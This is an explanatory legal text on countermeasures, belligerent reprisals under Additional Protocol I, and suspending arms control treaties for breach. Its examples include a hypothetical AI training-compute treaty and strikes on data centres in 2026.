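In 1972, in a case between India and Pakistan about flights over Indian territory, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state cannot disable a jurisdiction clause by suspending the treaty that contains it, because one purpose of the clause may be to let a court decide whether the suspension is valid. The Commission applied the same reasoning to countermeasures. Suppose states A and B have agreed to submit their aviation disputes to arbitration, and B breaches its obligations. A may be entitled to ground B's airlines in response, but it must still arbitrate disputes over both the breach and the grounding.

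The rule on diplomats draws heavily on the Court's 1980 judgment on the occupation of the United States embassy in Tehran. The Court held that diplomatic law already provides remedies for misconduct by diplomats, such as expulsion, so a state may not violate their immunity in response to it. The International Law Commission added that if states could target diplomats as a countermeasure, the diplomats would become "resident hostages". In its July draft, the Commission also wrote that states most need diplomatic channels when a dispute has strained their relations, but it left this sentence out of the final commentary.

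A may still expel B's ambassador as an act of retorsion. It may also withhold lesser diplomatic privileges if it meets the ordinary conditions for countermeasures. It may not search the embassy or arrest the ambassador.

### From the 1996 draft to the 2001 text

The rule began as a list of forbidden conduct. The Commission had provisionally adopted it by 1995 as draft article 14, "Prohibited countermeasures" (United Nations, *State responsibility*), and it became Article 50 in the complete draft of 1996. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Tams 2002) lists the five things it prohibited: force, derogation from basic human rights, violations of diplomatic inviolability, "extreme economic or political coercion", and any breach of a peremptory norm.

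When the Commission revised the draft, some members wanted to replace the list with a general formula, such as one referring only to peremptory norms, but the majority thought naming specific obligations would make the rule clearer. Tams considers the removal of the prohibition on economic and political coercion the most important change. State practice did not support the prohibition, and the Commission thought proportionality gave the target enough protection. An embargo is therefore not unlawful under Article 50 merely because it causes severe economic damage.

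The Commission also added the rule on dispute settlement and moved diplomatic inviolability into the new second paragraph beside it. The humanitarian class is new as a separate item, but the Commission had already addressed its subject. The judges in *Kupreškić* relied in 2000 on the Commission's earlier commentary on "basic human rights", which discussed the ban on reprisals in the article common to all four Geneva Conventions. The 2001 text probably made explicit a protection that the Commission had previously treated as part of human rights.

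### What the word "affect" adds

The 1996 draft prohibited conduct "derogating from" basic human rights, while the final text provides that countermeasures shall not "affect" obligations that protect them. The older wording most naturally describes a state withholding the right itself, for example by detaining B's nationals without trial. The newer wording can also cover a measure formally directed at something else.

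Suppose that state A has a trade agreement to supply state B with insulin and stops deliveries in response to a breach by B. Formally, A is suspending only a commercial obligation, but people with diabetes in B may die. If A also has a human rights obligation towards those people, the countermeasure affects that obligation, and A cannot defend the measure by classifying it as trade policy.

The Commission discussed this problem in connection with economic sanctions, quoting a 1997 comment by the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee distinguished pressure on a country's "governing elite" from the suffering that sanctions inflict on its most vulnerable people, and insisted that states imposing sanctions take full account of the Covenant. The Commission also drew analogies with the ban on starving civilians as a method of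 warfare and with the rule, common to both UN human rights covenants, that no people may be deprived of its own means of subsistence.

In the July draft, the International Law Commission presented the subject mainly as a debate about Security Council sanctions, which the Articles do not cover, and only noted that the committee's comment extended to measures by individual states. The final commentary applies the comment directly to countermeasures by individual states, which suggests that the Commission came to see civilian suffering as a limit on such countermeasures.

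This does not make every harmful sanction unlawful. The Commission accepted that a countermeasure may bankrupt companies that had no part in the dispute. Article 50 protects obligations, so the insulin example depends on whether A owes any obligation to patients in B. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, which a patient in a foreign hospital ordinarily is not. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has no such clause, but the extent of its duties abroad is disputed. The word "affect" therefore covers a countermeasure's side effects only if they would breach a protected obligation.

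### The gap between Article 50(1)(c) and Article 60(5)

The Commission modelled the humanitarian category in Article 50(1)(c) on Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention. Bans on reprisals are only one example of a protected provision in Article 60(5), but Article 50(1)(c) mentions only obligations "prohibiting reprisals". Read literally, Article 50(1)(c) allows a state to withhold performance of some humanitarian obligations as a countermeasure, even though it may not suspend them for breach.

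On a narrow reading, Article 50(1)(c) protects only the bans on reprisals. The wording supports this reading, since the Commission had the longer formula available and used only the last part. The commentary also supports it, describing the class as dealing with humanitarian law "with regard to reprisals". Any other humanitarian obligation would be covered by Article 50 only if it protected fundamental human rights or arose under a peremptory norm.

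On a broad reading, the class covers humanitarian obligations generally, as Article 60(5) does. Supporters of this reading can argue that the Commission would hardly have modelled the class on Article 60(5) if it had wanted a much weaker rule, and that prisoners suffer equally whether their captor calls its conduct suspension or a countermeasure. Crawford's description of the law in *Counter-measures as Interim Measures*, written before the Commission finished its work, also favours this reading. He referred to a prohibition of countermeasures that violate the "rights of protected persons under international humanitarian law", without limiting it to bans on reprisals. Crawford later guided the revision of the Articles, so his view deserves some weight, but he was summarising the law in a sentence, not interpreting the 2001 text.

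The narrow reading fits the words better, but under the Geneva Conventions it takes less protection away from people than it first appears to. The Third Convention prohibits reprisals against prisoners of war in general terms. If A withholds food from B's captured soldiers because of something B did, that is a reprisal and violates the ban, even though the duty to provide food is in a different article. The ban on reprisals therefore protects most of what the Convention promises to prisoners.

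The gap exists in a humanitarian treaty that does not ban reprisals. Suppose A and B agree to send each other rescue teams after earthquakes. B breaks the treaty, an earthquake strikes B, and A keeps its teams at home. Article 60(5) would probably prevent A from suspending the duty. On the narrow reading, Article 50(1)(c) would not prevent A from withholding the teams as a countermeasure, and it is doubtful that people in B have a fundamental human right to A's rescue teams. B could still object that the response is disproportionate, since people may die, and that A could have chosen a reversible measure. These objections are serious but depend on the facts, whereas Article 50, if it applied, would rule out the measure regardless of the facts.

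Article 50 is wider than Article 60(5) in one respect, because it does not depend on the kind of treaty that contains the obligation. The duty to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate probably falls outside Article 60(5), but Article 50(1)(b) protects it if the right to be told is a fundamental human right. In *LaGrand*, the International Court left open whether that right is a human right at all.

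| A's obligation | May A suspend it after B's material breach? | May A withhold it as a countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed B's captured soldiers | No | No, on either reading |
| Send B its official translation of the Third Geneva Convention | Yes | Yes |
| Tell B's arrested nationals that they may contact their consulate | Probably | Only if this is not a fundamental human right |
| Send rescue teams to B, under a humanitarian treaty with no ban on reprisals | Probably not | Perhaps on the narrow reading; no on the broad one |

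### Prisoners of war after the Eritrea-Ethiopia war

One international body has considered an argument about prisoners of war that was based on Article 50. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. The Third Geneva Convention requires states to release and repatriate prisoners of war without delay after active hostilities end. Ethiopia began releasing its prisoners but then suspended the releases while it pressed Eritrea to account for missing Ethiopian soldiers.

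Eritrea argued before the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body created by the two states' peace agreement, that Ethiopia could not justify the suspension as a countermeasure. It relied on both the human rights and the humanitarian classes in Article 50. According to the summary in *Countermeasures*, the Claims Commission found Eritrea's arguments "well founded in law" in its partial award of 1 July 2003, but insufficient to establish that Ethiopia had violated its duty to repatriate. The Claims Commission did not refer to the Articles in its own reasoning.

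The Claims Commission did hold Ethiopia liable for a later 74-day delay in repatriating 1,287 prisoners in 2002. It also kept an element of reciprocity, because it thought it proper to expect each side's conduct over repatriation to be reasonable and broadly commensurate with the other's. So a state may not use prisoners as leverage, but a tribunal may consider the other side's conduct when deciding how quickly the state should have released them.

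The award does not settle which of the two readings is right. On the broad reading, Article 50(1)(c) directly protects the duty to repatriate. On the narrow reading it does not, because that duty is not itself a ban on reprisals, but holding prisoners to put pressure on their government looks very much like a reprisal against them. Eritrea could also argue that continued detention violated the prisoners' fundamental right to liberty. The Claims Commission endorsed Eritrea's arguments without choosing among these grounds. Its endorsement also did not decide the claim, so the award gives the rule only modest support.

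### Obligations owed to others

Even when an obligation falls outside Article 50, a state may have no lawful way to stop performing it, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the wrongdoer. Suppose states A, B and C share a lake and promise one another not to discharge sewage into it. If B breaks the promise, A cannot retaliate in kind without also polluting C's water. C, which has done nothing wrong, would then have a valid complaint against A.

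This protection depends on how a state performs the obligation. A multilateral aviation treaty binds A towards many states, but A can close its airports to B's aircraft and leave them open to C's. The same is true of many diplomatic privileges. A cannot single out B if one act or omission performs the obligation towards every party at once, as with the lake.

It also matters whether the outsider has a right or only an interest, since incidental losses give no ground for complaint. Tribunals disagreed about whether investors had such rights in cases over Mexico's tax on soft drinks made with certain sweeteners. In 2007 the majority in *Archer Daniels Midland* held that the substantive obligations of the North American Free Trade Agreement ran only between the states. In 2008 the tribunal in *Corn Products* held that the agreement gave American investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure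 against their government could not remove. Whether a countermeasure works can therefore depend on whether the treaty gives rights to private persons.

International organisations can hold such rights too. In the Commission's example, an organisation has its headquarters in A. If A expelled the organisation's officials from B to punish B, it would violate its obligations to the organisation, and B's breach would be no excuse. Inspection agreements can have the same effect. States without nuclear weapons commonly conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state that shut out the agency's inspectors because its neighbour had cheated would break its own agreement with the agency.

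This protection is weaker than Article 50 in two ways. First, C can give it up, because a state's valid consent to an act removes the act's wrongfulness towards that state. If C agrees to let A pollute the lake for a month, only B can still complain, and the countermeasure may excuse A towards B. If there were forty innocent parties, A would need consent from all of them. Second, the protection doesn't stop A from suspending an interdependent obligation under Article 60(2), for which A needs nobody's consent.

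### States that are not themselves injured

So far A has been an injured state, but Article 48 also allows states that are not injured to demand that a wrongdoer stop if it has broken an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, or one that protects a collective interest of a group to which they belong. If B tortures its own citizens, for instance, C can demand that it stop. Tams explains that this right does not automatically let C use every other remedy. Article 54 preserves C's right to take "lawful measures" but does not specify whether those include countermeasures.

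The practice the Commission reviewed shows why it left the question open. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States and several European countries suspended the Polish airline's landing rights without following the suspension procedures in the aviation treaties. The United States did the same to the Soviet airline. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required. It then banned the flights at once, saying that President Milošević had forfeited his government's right to notice "on moral and political grounds". These states acted as though they had a right to take countermeasures, but Britain's explanation did not claim one. When the Netherlands suspended aid to Suriname in 1982 over human rights violations, it relied instead on a fundamental change of circumstances.

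Governments were also divided. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, count 35 governments that addressed the question at the UN in 2000 and 2001. Six were in favour, thirteen against and ten cautious. The Commission may also have worried that a more ambitious rule would endanger support for the Articles as a whole.

Practice has grown since then, with sanctions against Zimbabwe, Syria, Venezuela, Myanmar, Russia and others. Several scholars, including Martin Dawidowicz, conclude that custom now permits countermeasures by uninjured states. Jackson and Paddeu are more cautious, pointing out that many sanctions may break no obligation, in which case they are retorsion and not evidence about countermeasures. Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether freezing a foreign state's assets breaks an obligation. Most of the practice is also Western, and states rarely cite countermeasures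 as their legal justification.

Governments that have stated a view disagree on whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Italy and Poland have endorsed such a right, at least in some circumstances, while Canada, China and France have rejected it or found too little support for it. The United States has reportedly tried to avoid the question by arguing that allies that financed Ukraine's defence are "specially affected" by Russia's aggression, which would make them injured states.

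The European Union's decisions of December 2025 did not resolve the matter either. The EU immobilised Russian central bank assets indefinitely, but chose to finance its new loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the markets instead of using those assets. A freeze is easier to defend than a transfer because a state can reverse it and may not need to justify it as a countermeasure.

Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures therefore remained unsettled in 2026. Even if they may, they could hardly refuse to perform obligations that Article 50 requires the injured state to keep performing. The uncertainty matters most for human rights treaties, because a government's breach may injure no other state. It matters much less for disarmament treaties and other interdependent obligations, whose breach can injure every party.

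## The ban on belligerent reprisals in Additional Protocol I

Belligerent reprisals, unlike countermeasures, may involve force. In July 1863, after Confederate forces had murdered and enslaved captured Union soldiers, President Lincoln ordered his army to execute a Confederate soldier for every Union soldier killed in breach of the laws of war.

States have since banned reprisals against one group after another, and Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention and Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility refer to bans of this kind. The longest list of these bans is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, mainly in wars between states.

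### What a lawful reprisal required

Customary law never permitted reprisals purely for revenge. Britain's military manual gives nine conditions for a lawful reprisal, and Lindsay Moir, an international lawyer at the University of Hull, lists them all in *Reserving the objectionable* (2024).

Suppose states A and B are at war and B's army is shooting the soldiers it captures from A. A may respond with a reprisal only if B's acts are serious and manifestly unlawful. A must first try other reasonable ways of making B stop, such as protests, and give reasonable notice of what it will do if they fail. Only the highest level of A's government may make this decision, not a field commander. A must announce the act as a reprisal, so that B knows what it has to stop doing, and direct it against B's personnel or property. A may then, for example, use a normally forbidden weapon against B's troops.

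A's response need not be of the same kind as B's violation, but it may not significantly exceed that violation in degree or effect. It must end when B's violations end. If B expresses regret, promises that the shootings will not recur and punishes the soldiers immediately responsible, A loses its justification for reprisals, since their only lawful purpose is to make the enemy obey the law.

Belligerents have found these conditions easy to abuse. There is seldom a neutral body to establish whether B shot the prisoners. If B denies it, B will treat A's reprisal as the first violation and respond with its own. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both justified escalating indiscriminate bombing this way. The V in Germany's V-weapons stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation.

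Defenders of reprisals argue mostly that the threat of them deters violations. The British lawyer Gerald Draper thought that fear of reprisals had done more for the law of war than their use. That is hard to prove or disprove, because nobody can count the violations that fear prevented. There is much wider agreement that reprisals, once carried out, tend to escalate.

Just Security's *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust* (2026) offers an explanation. A reprisal works only if the enemy believes that it did what it is accused of, that the reprisal is a response to that conduct, and that the reprisal will stop when the conduct does. Two governments that trusted each other that much would probably not be fighting the kind of war in which reprisals occur.

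### From prisoners of war to the natural environment

The first treaty ban, in 1929, protected prisoners of war. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 kept it and added others:

- The First Convention bars reprisals against the wounded and sick on land, and against medical and religious personnel, medical buildings and equipment (Article 46).
- The Second gives similar protection at sea, including to the shipwrecked and to hospital ships (Article 47).
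- The Third repeats the ban for prisoners of war (Article 13).
- The Fourth protects civilians in the enemy's hands, chiefly those in occupied territory, and their property (Article 33).

The 1954 Hague Convention extended the ban on reprisals to cultural property, but a large gap remained. If B bombed A's cities, A could lawfully bomb B's cities in return, provided it met the conditions for reprisals, because B's civilians in their own country were not in A's hands. Additional Protocol I closed that gap with seven provisions.

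| Article | Protected from reprisals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The wounded, sick and shipwrecked; medical and religious personnel, units and equipment | A field hospital |
| 51(6) | The civilian population and individual civilians | The residents of an enemy city |
| 52(1) | Civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective | A school or an office block |
| 53(c) | Historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that are part of the heritage of peoples | A cathedral |
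| 54(4) | Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population | A drinking-water plant |
| 55(2) | The natural environment | A forest |
| 56(4) | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and military objectives at or near them, where an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | A hydroelectric dam |

Between parties to the Protocol, this leaves little besides enemy forces and military objectives, which a belligerent may attack anyway. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, writes that a reprisal against them could still consist of using a lawful weapon in an unlawful manner or using a prohibited weapon. The second option is unavailable where a treaty bans the weapon in all circumstances, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

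### *Kupreškić* and its critics

At the diplomatic conference, 77 states voted for Article 51, sixteen abstained, and only France voted against. The Protocol now has 174 parties, including China, compared with 196 for the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are among the states that are not parties. If the ban on reprisals against enemy civilians exists only in the treaty, those states may still carry out such reprisals under the older conditions. If the ban is also customary law, it binds them too, except for any state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

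The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Kupreškić*, its 2000 judgment on the attack at Ahmići, that the ban is customary law. The judges accepted that no such customary rule existed before 1977 and that later practice was hard to find. They reasoned that fundamental humanitarian principles can become law through states' convictions about what the law requires, even where practice is scarce or inconsistent. They cited as evidence a 1970 General Assembly resolution, the large number of parties to the Protocol, a 1983 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross about the Iran-Iraq war, an earlier decision of the tribunal and the International Law Commission's work on countermeasures.

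The judges also objected in principle that reprisals harm people who had no part in the original crime and who may share nothing with the perpetrators except a nationality. They added that prosecution for war crimes was beginning to offer a better means of enforcement.

Critics, including the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, have attacked nearly every step. The judges did not need to rely on customary law, because Bosnia and Croatia were both parties to the Protocol without reservations, and the Fourth Geneva Convention protected the victims, who were already in the power of enemy forces. The evidence for a customary rule was also thin, since a resolution from 1970 cannot show what states believed after 1977, and the Red Cross is not a state. A government that accepts a rule by treaty does not thereby accept that the rule would bind it without the treaty. The British manual calls the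 tribunal's reasoning "unconvincing".

Moir concedes much of this but defends one argument. Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions, sets minimum standards for civil wars and forbids violence against people taking no active part in hostilities "at any time and in any place whatsoever". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that these standards are also a minimum for wars between states. If they rule out reprisals against civilians in a civil war, it would be absurd to allow them in a war between states.

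The first step is the weak point. Article 3 does not mention reprisals, and many lawyers read it as protecting only people whom a party already holds, not the inhabitants of a city under bombardment. Greenwood considered the article a very thin basis for a customary rule. The words "in any place whatsoever" do favour Moir, but it is not unreasonable to think that the drafters of 1949 had prisoners and detainees in mind.

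### The Red Cross rules and the states that object

The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law does not go as far as the tribunal did. Rule 145 sets strict conditions for any reprisal that international law does not already prohibit. Rule 146 bans reprisals against persons protected by the Geneva Conventions, and Rule 147 bans them against objects protected by those Conventions or by the 1954 convention on cultural property. Neither ban covers everything on the Protocol's list.

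The study found it difficult to conclude that a ban on reprisals against civilians in their own country had yet become custom, because of a small amount of contrary practice. It found it equally difficult to assert that a right to such reprisals still existed. *Water Under Fire* (Kebebew, 2026), an article on attacks against desalination plants, reports a similar finding under Rule 147, that practice is limited and does not clearly support a rule permitting reprisals against objects.

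The United States is the most consistent opponent of a customary ban. At the conference, its delegate warned that a nation could not absorb massive and continuing attacks on its civilians "without a response in kind". The Defense Department's law of war manual, updated in July 2023, maintains that customary law generally permits reprisals and that the Protocol's bans remove a deterrent that protects civilians. But it also warns that reprisals are unlikely to work and may provoke further reprisals.

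Several other apparent objectors look less firm on closer inspection. Germany, Italy and Egypt joined the Protocol with statements that they might react to violations by "all means admissible under international law", which leaves open whether that includes reprisals against civilians. Egypt told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that the bans are customary law. In 2022 Germany welcomed the International Law Commission's recognition that reprisals against the natural environment are prohibited.

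France's position is less clear. Its 2022 military manual states that civilians must never be the object of reprisals, but in comments to the Commission published that year, France denied that the ban on reprisals against the environment was customary law. Israel denied that any of the Protocol's articles on reprisals were customary law, though it apparently approved of the environmental ban as a development of the law.

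Some of the votes that Moir counts are weaker evidence than they look. In 2007, for example, the United States was the only state to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the rights of the child, which recalled that civilians must not be the object of reprisals. The resolution was long, and both the United States and the many states in favour may have voted as they did for reasons unrelated to that clause.

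The Iran-Iraq war is better evidence, because Iraq openly justified attacks on Iranian cities as reprisals and neither state was a party to the Protocol at the time. The Security Council demanded an end to all attacks on civilian targets, and Britain complained that both sides were ignoring their obligations to civilians. Moir infers that these obligations must have been customary. That is plausible, though Britain could also have thought that the attacks did not meet the old conditions for a lawful reprisal.

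Moir concludes that the ban is more likely than not customary law, but that it does not bind Britain and the United States, its two most determined opponents, because they are persistent objectors. The evidence supports this modest conclusion better than it supports the *Kupreškić* judgment.

### The British reservation

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so it needed a reservation to keep its freedom of action, and it made one when it ratified the treaty on 28 January 1998. Britain claims the right to take measures that Articles 51 to 55 would otherwise prohibit if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, civilian objects or the other things those articles protect. It attached most of the traditional conditions. The enemy must first have ignored a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The measures must be proportionate, comply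 with the Geneva Conventions, aim only at making the enemy stop, and end when it does. The reservation does not mention Articles 20 and 56, so it gives Britain no right of reprisal against hospitals or dams.

Moir argues that the reservation is invalid. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. In a Lieber Institute post, *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024), he points out that the Red Cross regarded the protection of civilians from hostilities as the main reason for holding the conference. East Germany told delegates that a reservation on reprisals would be incompatible with the Protocol's humanitarian purpose, and Mexico said that it would undermine the treaty's basis. Moir argues that a treaty meant to protect the victims of war can hardly allow a party to attack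 those victims to enforce it.

Britain has at least three replies. One is that no other party has objected since 1998, and under the Vienna Convention a state that stays silent for twelve months generally counts as having accepted a reservation. Moir answers that acceptance matters only for reservations that a state was allowed to make. Governments also stay silent for reasons other than agreement, such as a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid quarrels with allies.

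Britain could also argue that the threat of reprisals serves the Protocol's purpose by deterring attacks on civilians. Greenwood similarly warned that public opinion would not sustain an absolute ban if a state's own cities were under attack. Moir replies that reprisals provoke counter-reprisals, and that states gave up reprisals against prisoners of war without claiming that this left their own captured soldiers unprotected.

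The third reply comes from the drafting record. An early draft of the Protocol listed articles that no state could make reservations to, including the future Article 51. A committee voted to delete the list, and a later, shorter list that omitted Article 51 also failed. Moir notes that several states rejected the second list because it was incomplete and might have implied that every other article was open to reservations. Even so, the delegates knew how to bar reservations on reprisals and did not. The argument from purpose is too strong to dismiss, but the drafting record keeps it from being conclusive, and the Protocol does not require any court to settle the point.

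If the reservation is invalid, the consequences are also disputed. According to Moir, the possibilities range from Britain being bound by Article 51(6) as if it had made no reservation to Britain not being a party to the Protocol.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Red Cross published an updated commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention. Henckaerts (2025), who leads the project, describes it as drawing together seven decades of practice. The Convention bans reprisals only against people in the enemy's hands and their property, so the dispute about reprisals against everyone else concerns the Protocol and customary law.

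The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested customary law, because none of the three is a party to the Protocol. A strike on a desalination plant on the Iranian island of Qeshm reportedly cut off water to about thirty villages. Shortly afterwards, an Iranian drone damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain. Diakonia's *Statement on reported threats against civilians and civilian infrastructure in Iran* (2026) records that President Trump publicly threatened Iran's power plants and bridges in April. Iran threatened to respond in kind.

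These exchanges looked like reprisals, but according to Just Security, no party made a legal argument that its attacks were reprisals. The governments did not even claim to be responding to violations of the law. Kebebew likewise finds political and strategic justifications instead of legal ones, and treats the attacks as plain violations.

Their silence gives limited support to a customary ban, since a government that believed it had a right to bomb water plants in reprisal would have had good reason to say so. But a government may also avoid the word "reprisal" because it cannot meet the conditions for one, or because claiming the right would invite the enemy to claim it too. As of 2026 the American and British objections still stood, and no state had recently made a claim that openly tested them.

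### What an enemy can strike

The seven bans differ in scope and wording, but each protects people or physical things that an enemy could harm directly. Articles 51(6) and 55(2) prohibit "attacks" by way of reprisal, while the others prohibit reprisals more generally, which could include seizing a hospital's equipment without attacking the hospital. Article 56(4) covers some military objectives, whereas Article 52(1) covers only civilian objects.

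The bans on reprisals differ from a rule that would stop a state from suspending a promise. Suppose state A has agreed to share earthquake data with state B and stops doing so because B has bombed a school. People in B may be less safe as a result, but A has not attacked or seized anything the bans protect. The law of treaties and the law of countermeasures would determine whether A may withhold the data.

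An AI training limit is also a promise about a state's own conduct. The bans on reprisals can still apply if a state enforces the limit by attacking the place where the other side broke it.

### A data centre bombed over an AI treaty

Now suppose A and B are at war. Both are parties to the Protocol without reservations, and both have promised not to train any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP. B exceeds the limit in a commercial data centre, and A bombs the building, announcing that it is enforcing the AI treaty.

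The legality of the attack depends on whether the centre is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither requirement refers to breach of a treaty.

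If B's company is training a model to sell to banks and the armed forces have no use for the centre, the centre is a civilian object. Article 52(1) prohibits A from attacking it or making it the object of reprisals, so A cannot justify the bombing as a response to B's breach. The engineers inside are civilians, and Article 51(6) separately prohibits attacking them in reprisal.

If B's army uses the centre to select targets, A may attack the centre under the ordinary rules and doesn't need to resort to a reprisal. A would have the same right even if B had never trained a system above 10^24 FLOP.

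Whether A may bomb the data centre depends partly on whether the training run has finished. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of strikes in the 2026 war, concludes that a centre does not become a target merely because someone trained a model there before its deployment in the conflict. If B finished its run last month and its army now operates the model elsewhere, A may not bomb the site of the breach for that reason alone, even if B is using the model against A's troops. If the run is unfinished and B's army is going to use the result, A could probably treat the centre as a military objective, because an object's "purpose" includes its intended future use. But the same reasoning would apply to a run of 10^23 FLOP, which is well within the limit.

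A may also be unsure what the centre does, as Iran's attacks showed. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but, as Just Security points out, an attacker must identify a military objective before it strikes. A contract between Amazon and the armed forces is not enough to make a data centre a military objective, because that depends on what the particular building does. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. American and Israeli forces reportedly responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran, but Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, found too little information to judge those strikes.

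Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. On the dominant view, military use can make the whole building a military objective. A must still consider whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. States and lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian servers in the building. The United States and Israel would not count it, while the Red Cross would. On either view, A must count expected deaths and injuries among civilians in and around the building. Moffet and Travers add that cloud services may run hospitals, transport and water supplies, so the harm can extend well beyond the site.

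The result would be the same if A were outside the Protocol or had made a reservation like Britain's. The older customary rule allowed reprisals only in response to a violation of the law of war, and B's training run is not one. The British reservation applies only after serious and deliberate attacks on protected people or objects. So although the United States and Britain dispute the customary ban, neither position would justify bombing a civilian data centre over a breach of an AI treaty. The dispute would matter only if B had also violated the law of war, for example by bombing A's cities.

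Suppose A instead leaves the centre alone and trains its own system with 10^25 FLOP on its own territory. A has broken the limit, as B did, but it has not struck any person or object in B, and none of the seven articles prohibits what it has done.

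## Arms control treaties and weapons bans: which can be suspended for breach?

Whether state A may stop observing a limit because state B has broken it depends largely on why A accepted the limit. Lawyers still use Gerald Fitzmaurice's division of treaty obligations into reciprocal, interdependent and integral ones, which is based on this point.

Suppose states A, B and C agree in a treaty to exempt one another's diplomats from tax. The treaty binds all three, but it works as a set of two-way exchanges, so the obligation is reciprocal. If B starts taxing A's diplomats, A can tax B's in return without affecting C.

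Suppose states A, B and C agree to keep no more than 500 tanks each. A accepts the limit only because B and C accept it too, which makes the obligation interdependent. If B buys another 500 tanks, A cannot add tanks to deter B without also threatening C.

A promise not to commit genocide is an integral obligation, because a state has the same reason to keep it whatever other states do. Fitzmaurice also had in mind the Geneva Conventions and treaties on working conditions.

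One treaty can contain more than one type of obligation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must destroy its stockpile, a duty that looks interdependent, and must never use chemical weapons, a duty that looks closer to integral. The scheme does not settle how to treat an obligation that seems to belong to two types at once, and much of the disagreement about weapons bans comes from that gap.

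### Disarmament as the model of interdependence

The Commission had disarmament in mind when it wrote what became Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which lets any innocent party suspend a treaty with respect to itself. In its 1966 commentary, the Commission pointed out that state A might be unable to protect itself against a rearming state B if it still had to keep its promise to state C.

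The paragraph applies to any treaty "of such a character" that a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position. It does not mention disarmament, but Bruno Simma and Christian Tams, whose commentary Chatinakrob summarises, say it covers treaties on disarmament, on not using particular weapons and on not acquiring territory.

The Commission reused the idea in Article 42(b)(ii) of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a breach of an interdependent obligation injures every other party. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties and nuclear-free zones as examples. Article 42(b)(ii) refers to the character of the breach, rather than the character of the treaty as Article 60(2)(c) does.

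Suppose B buys a 501st tank when the limit is 500. The limit is essential to the treaty, and the treaty is of a kind that can be suspended for a material breach, so on a literal reading A could suspend it. But one tank does not radically change anyone's position, so A could not claim to be injured under Article 42(b)(ii). It would be strange if a breach too small to justify a countermeasure could justify suspending the whole treaty. According to Chatinakrob, several authorities avoid this result by requiring a substantial violation, so that a trivial breach of an essential provision would not be material.

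Some treaties contain their own rule on breach. Roscini (2014), in *International law, nuclear weapon-free zones and the proposed zone*, compares the five regional nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties. The treaties for the South Pacific and South-East Asia let a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if another party violates an essential provision. The other three let a party withdraw when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme national interests. Another party having a nuclear weapon would presumably count as such an event, so all five treaties let a party leave permanently after a serious breach, though the process is slow.

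### The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty

The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its parties could keep in Europe, and required them to exchange data and accept inspections. Russia suspended it on 12 December 2007, although the treaty had no suspension clause. Russia cited exceptional circumstances, including NATO's enlargement and the failure of NATO members to ratify an updated version. It then stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors.

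The United States kept performing its obligations for almost four years. On 22 November 2011 the State Department announced that the United States would stop performing certain obligations towards Russia. It would no longer send Russia its annual data or let Russian inspectors into its bases. It would still perform all its obligations towards the other parties, including the limits on equipment, and it offered to tell Russia about significant changes in its forces. Its allies in the treaty, along with Georgia and Moldova, took similar steps.

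The announcement did not cite a rule of international law, but the measures had the usual features of a countermeasure. They were directed at Russia alone, the United States could easily reverse them, and it said it would resume full performance if Russia did. They also show which obligations a state can stop performing towards one party alone. The United States could stop sending data to Russia while still sending it to Ukraine, but it could not exceed the tank limit towards Russia alone.

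Russia did not return to compliance. It stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023. The same day, NATO announced that the NATO members that were parties to it would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023 and applied towards every other party, so it released the United States from the limits as well as the inspections. Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention provides for this sort of release after a breach, but the United States did not rely on breach. It argued instead, in the language of Article 62, that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party, had fundamentally changed the circumstances on which the parties' consent depended.

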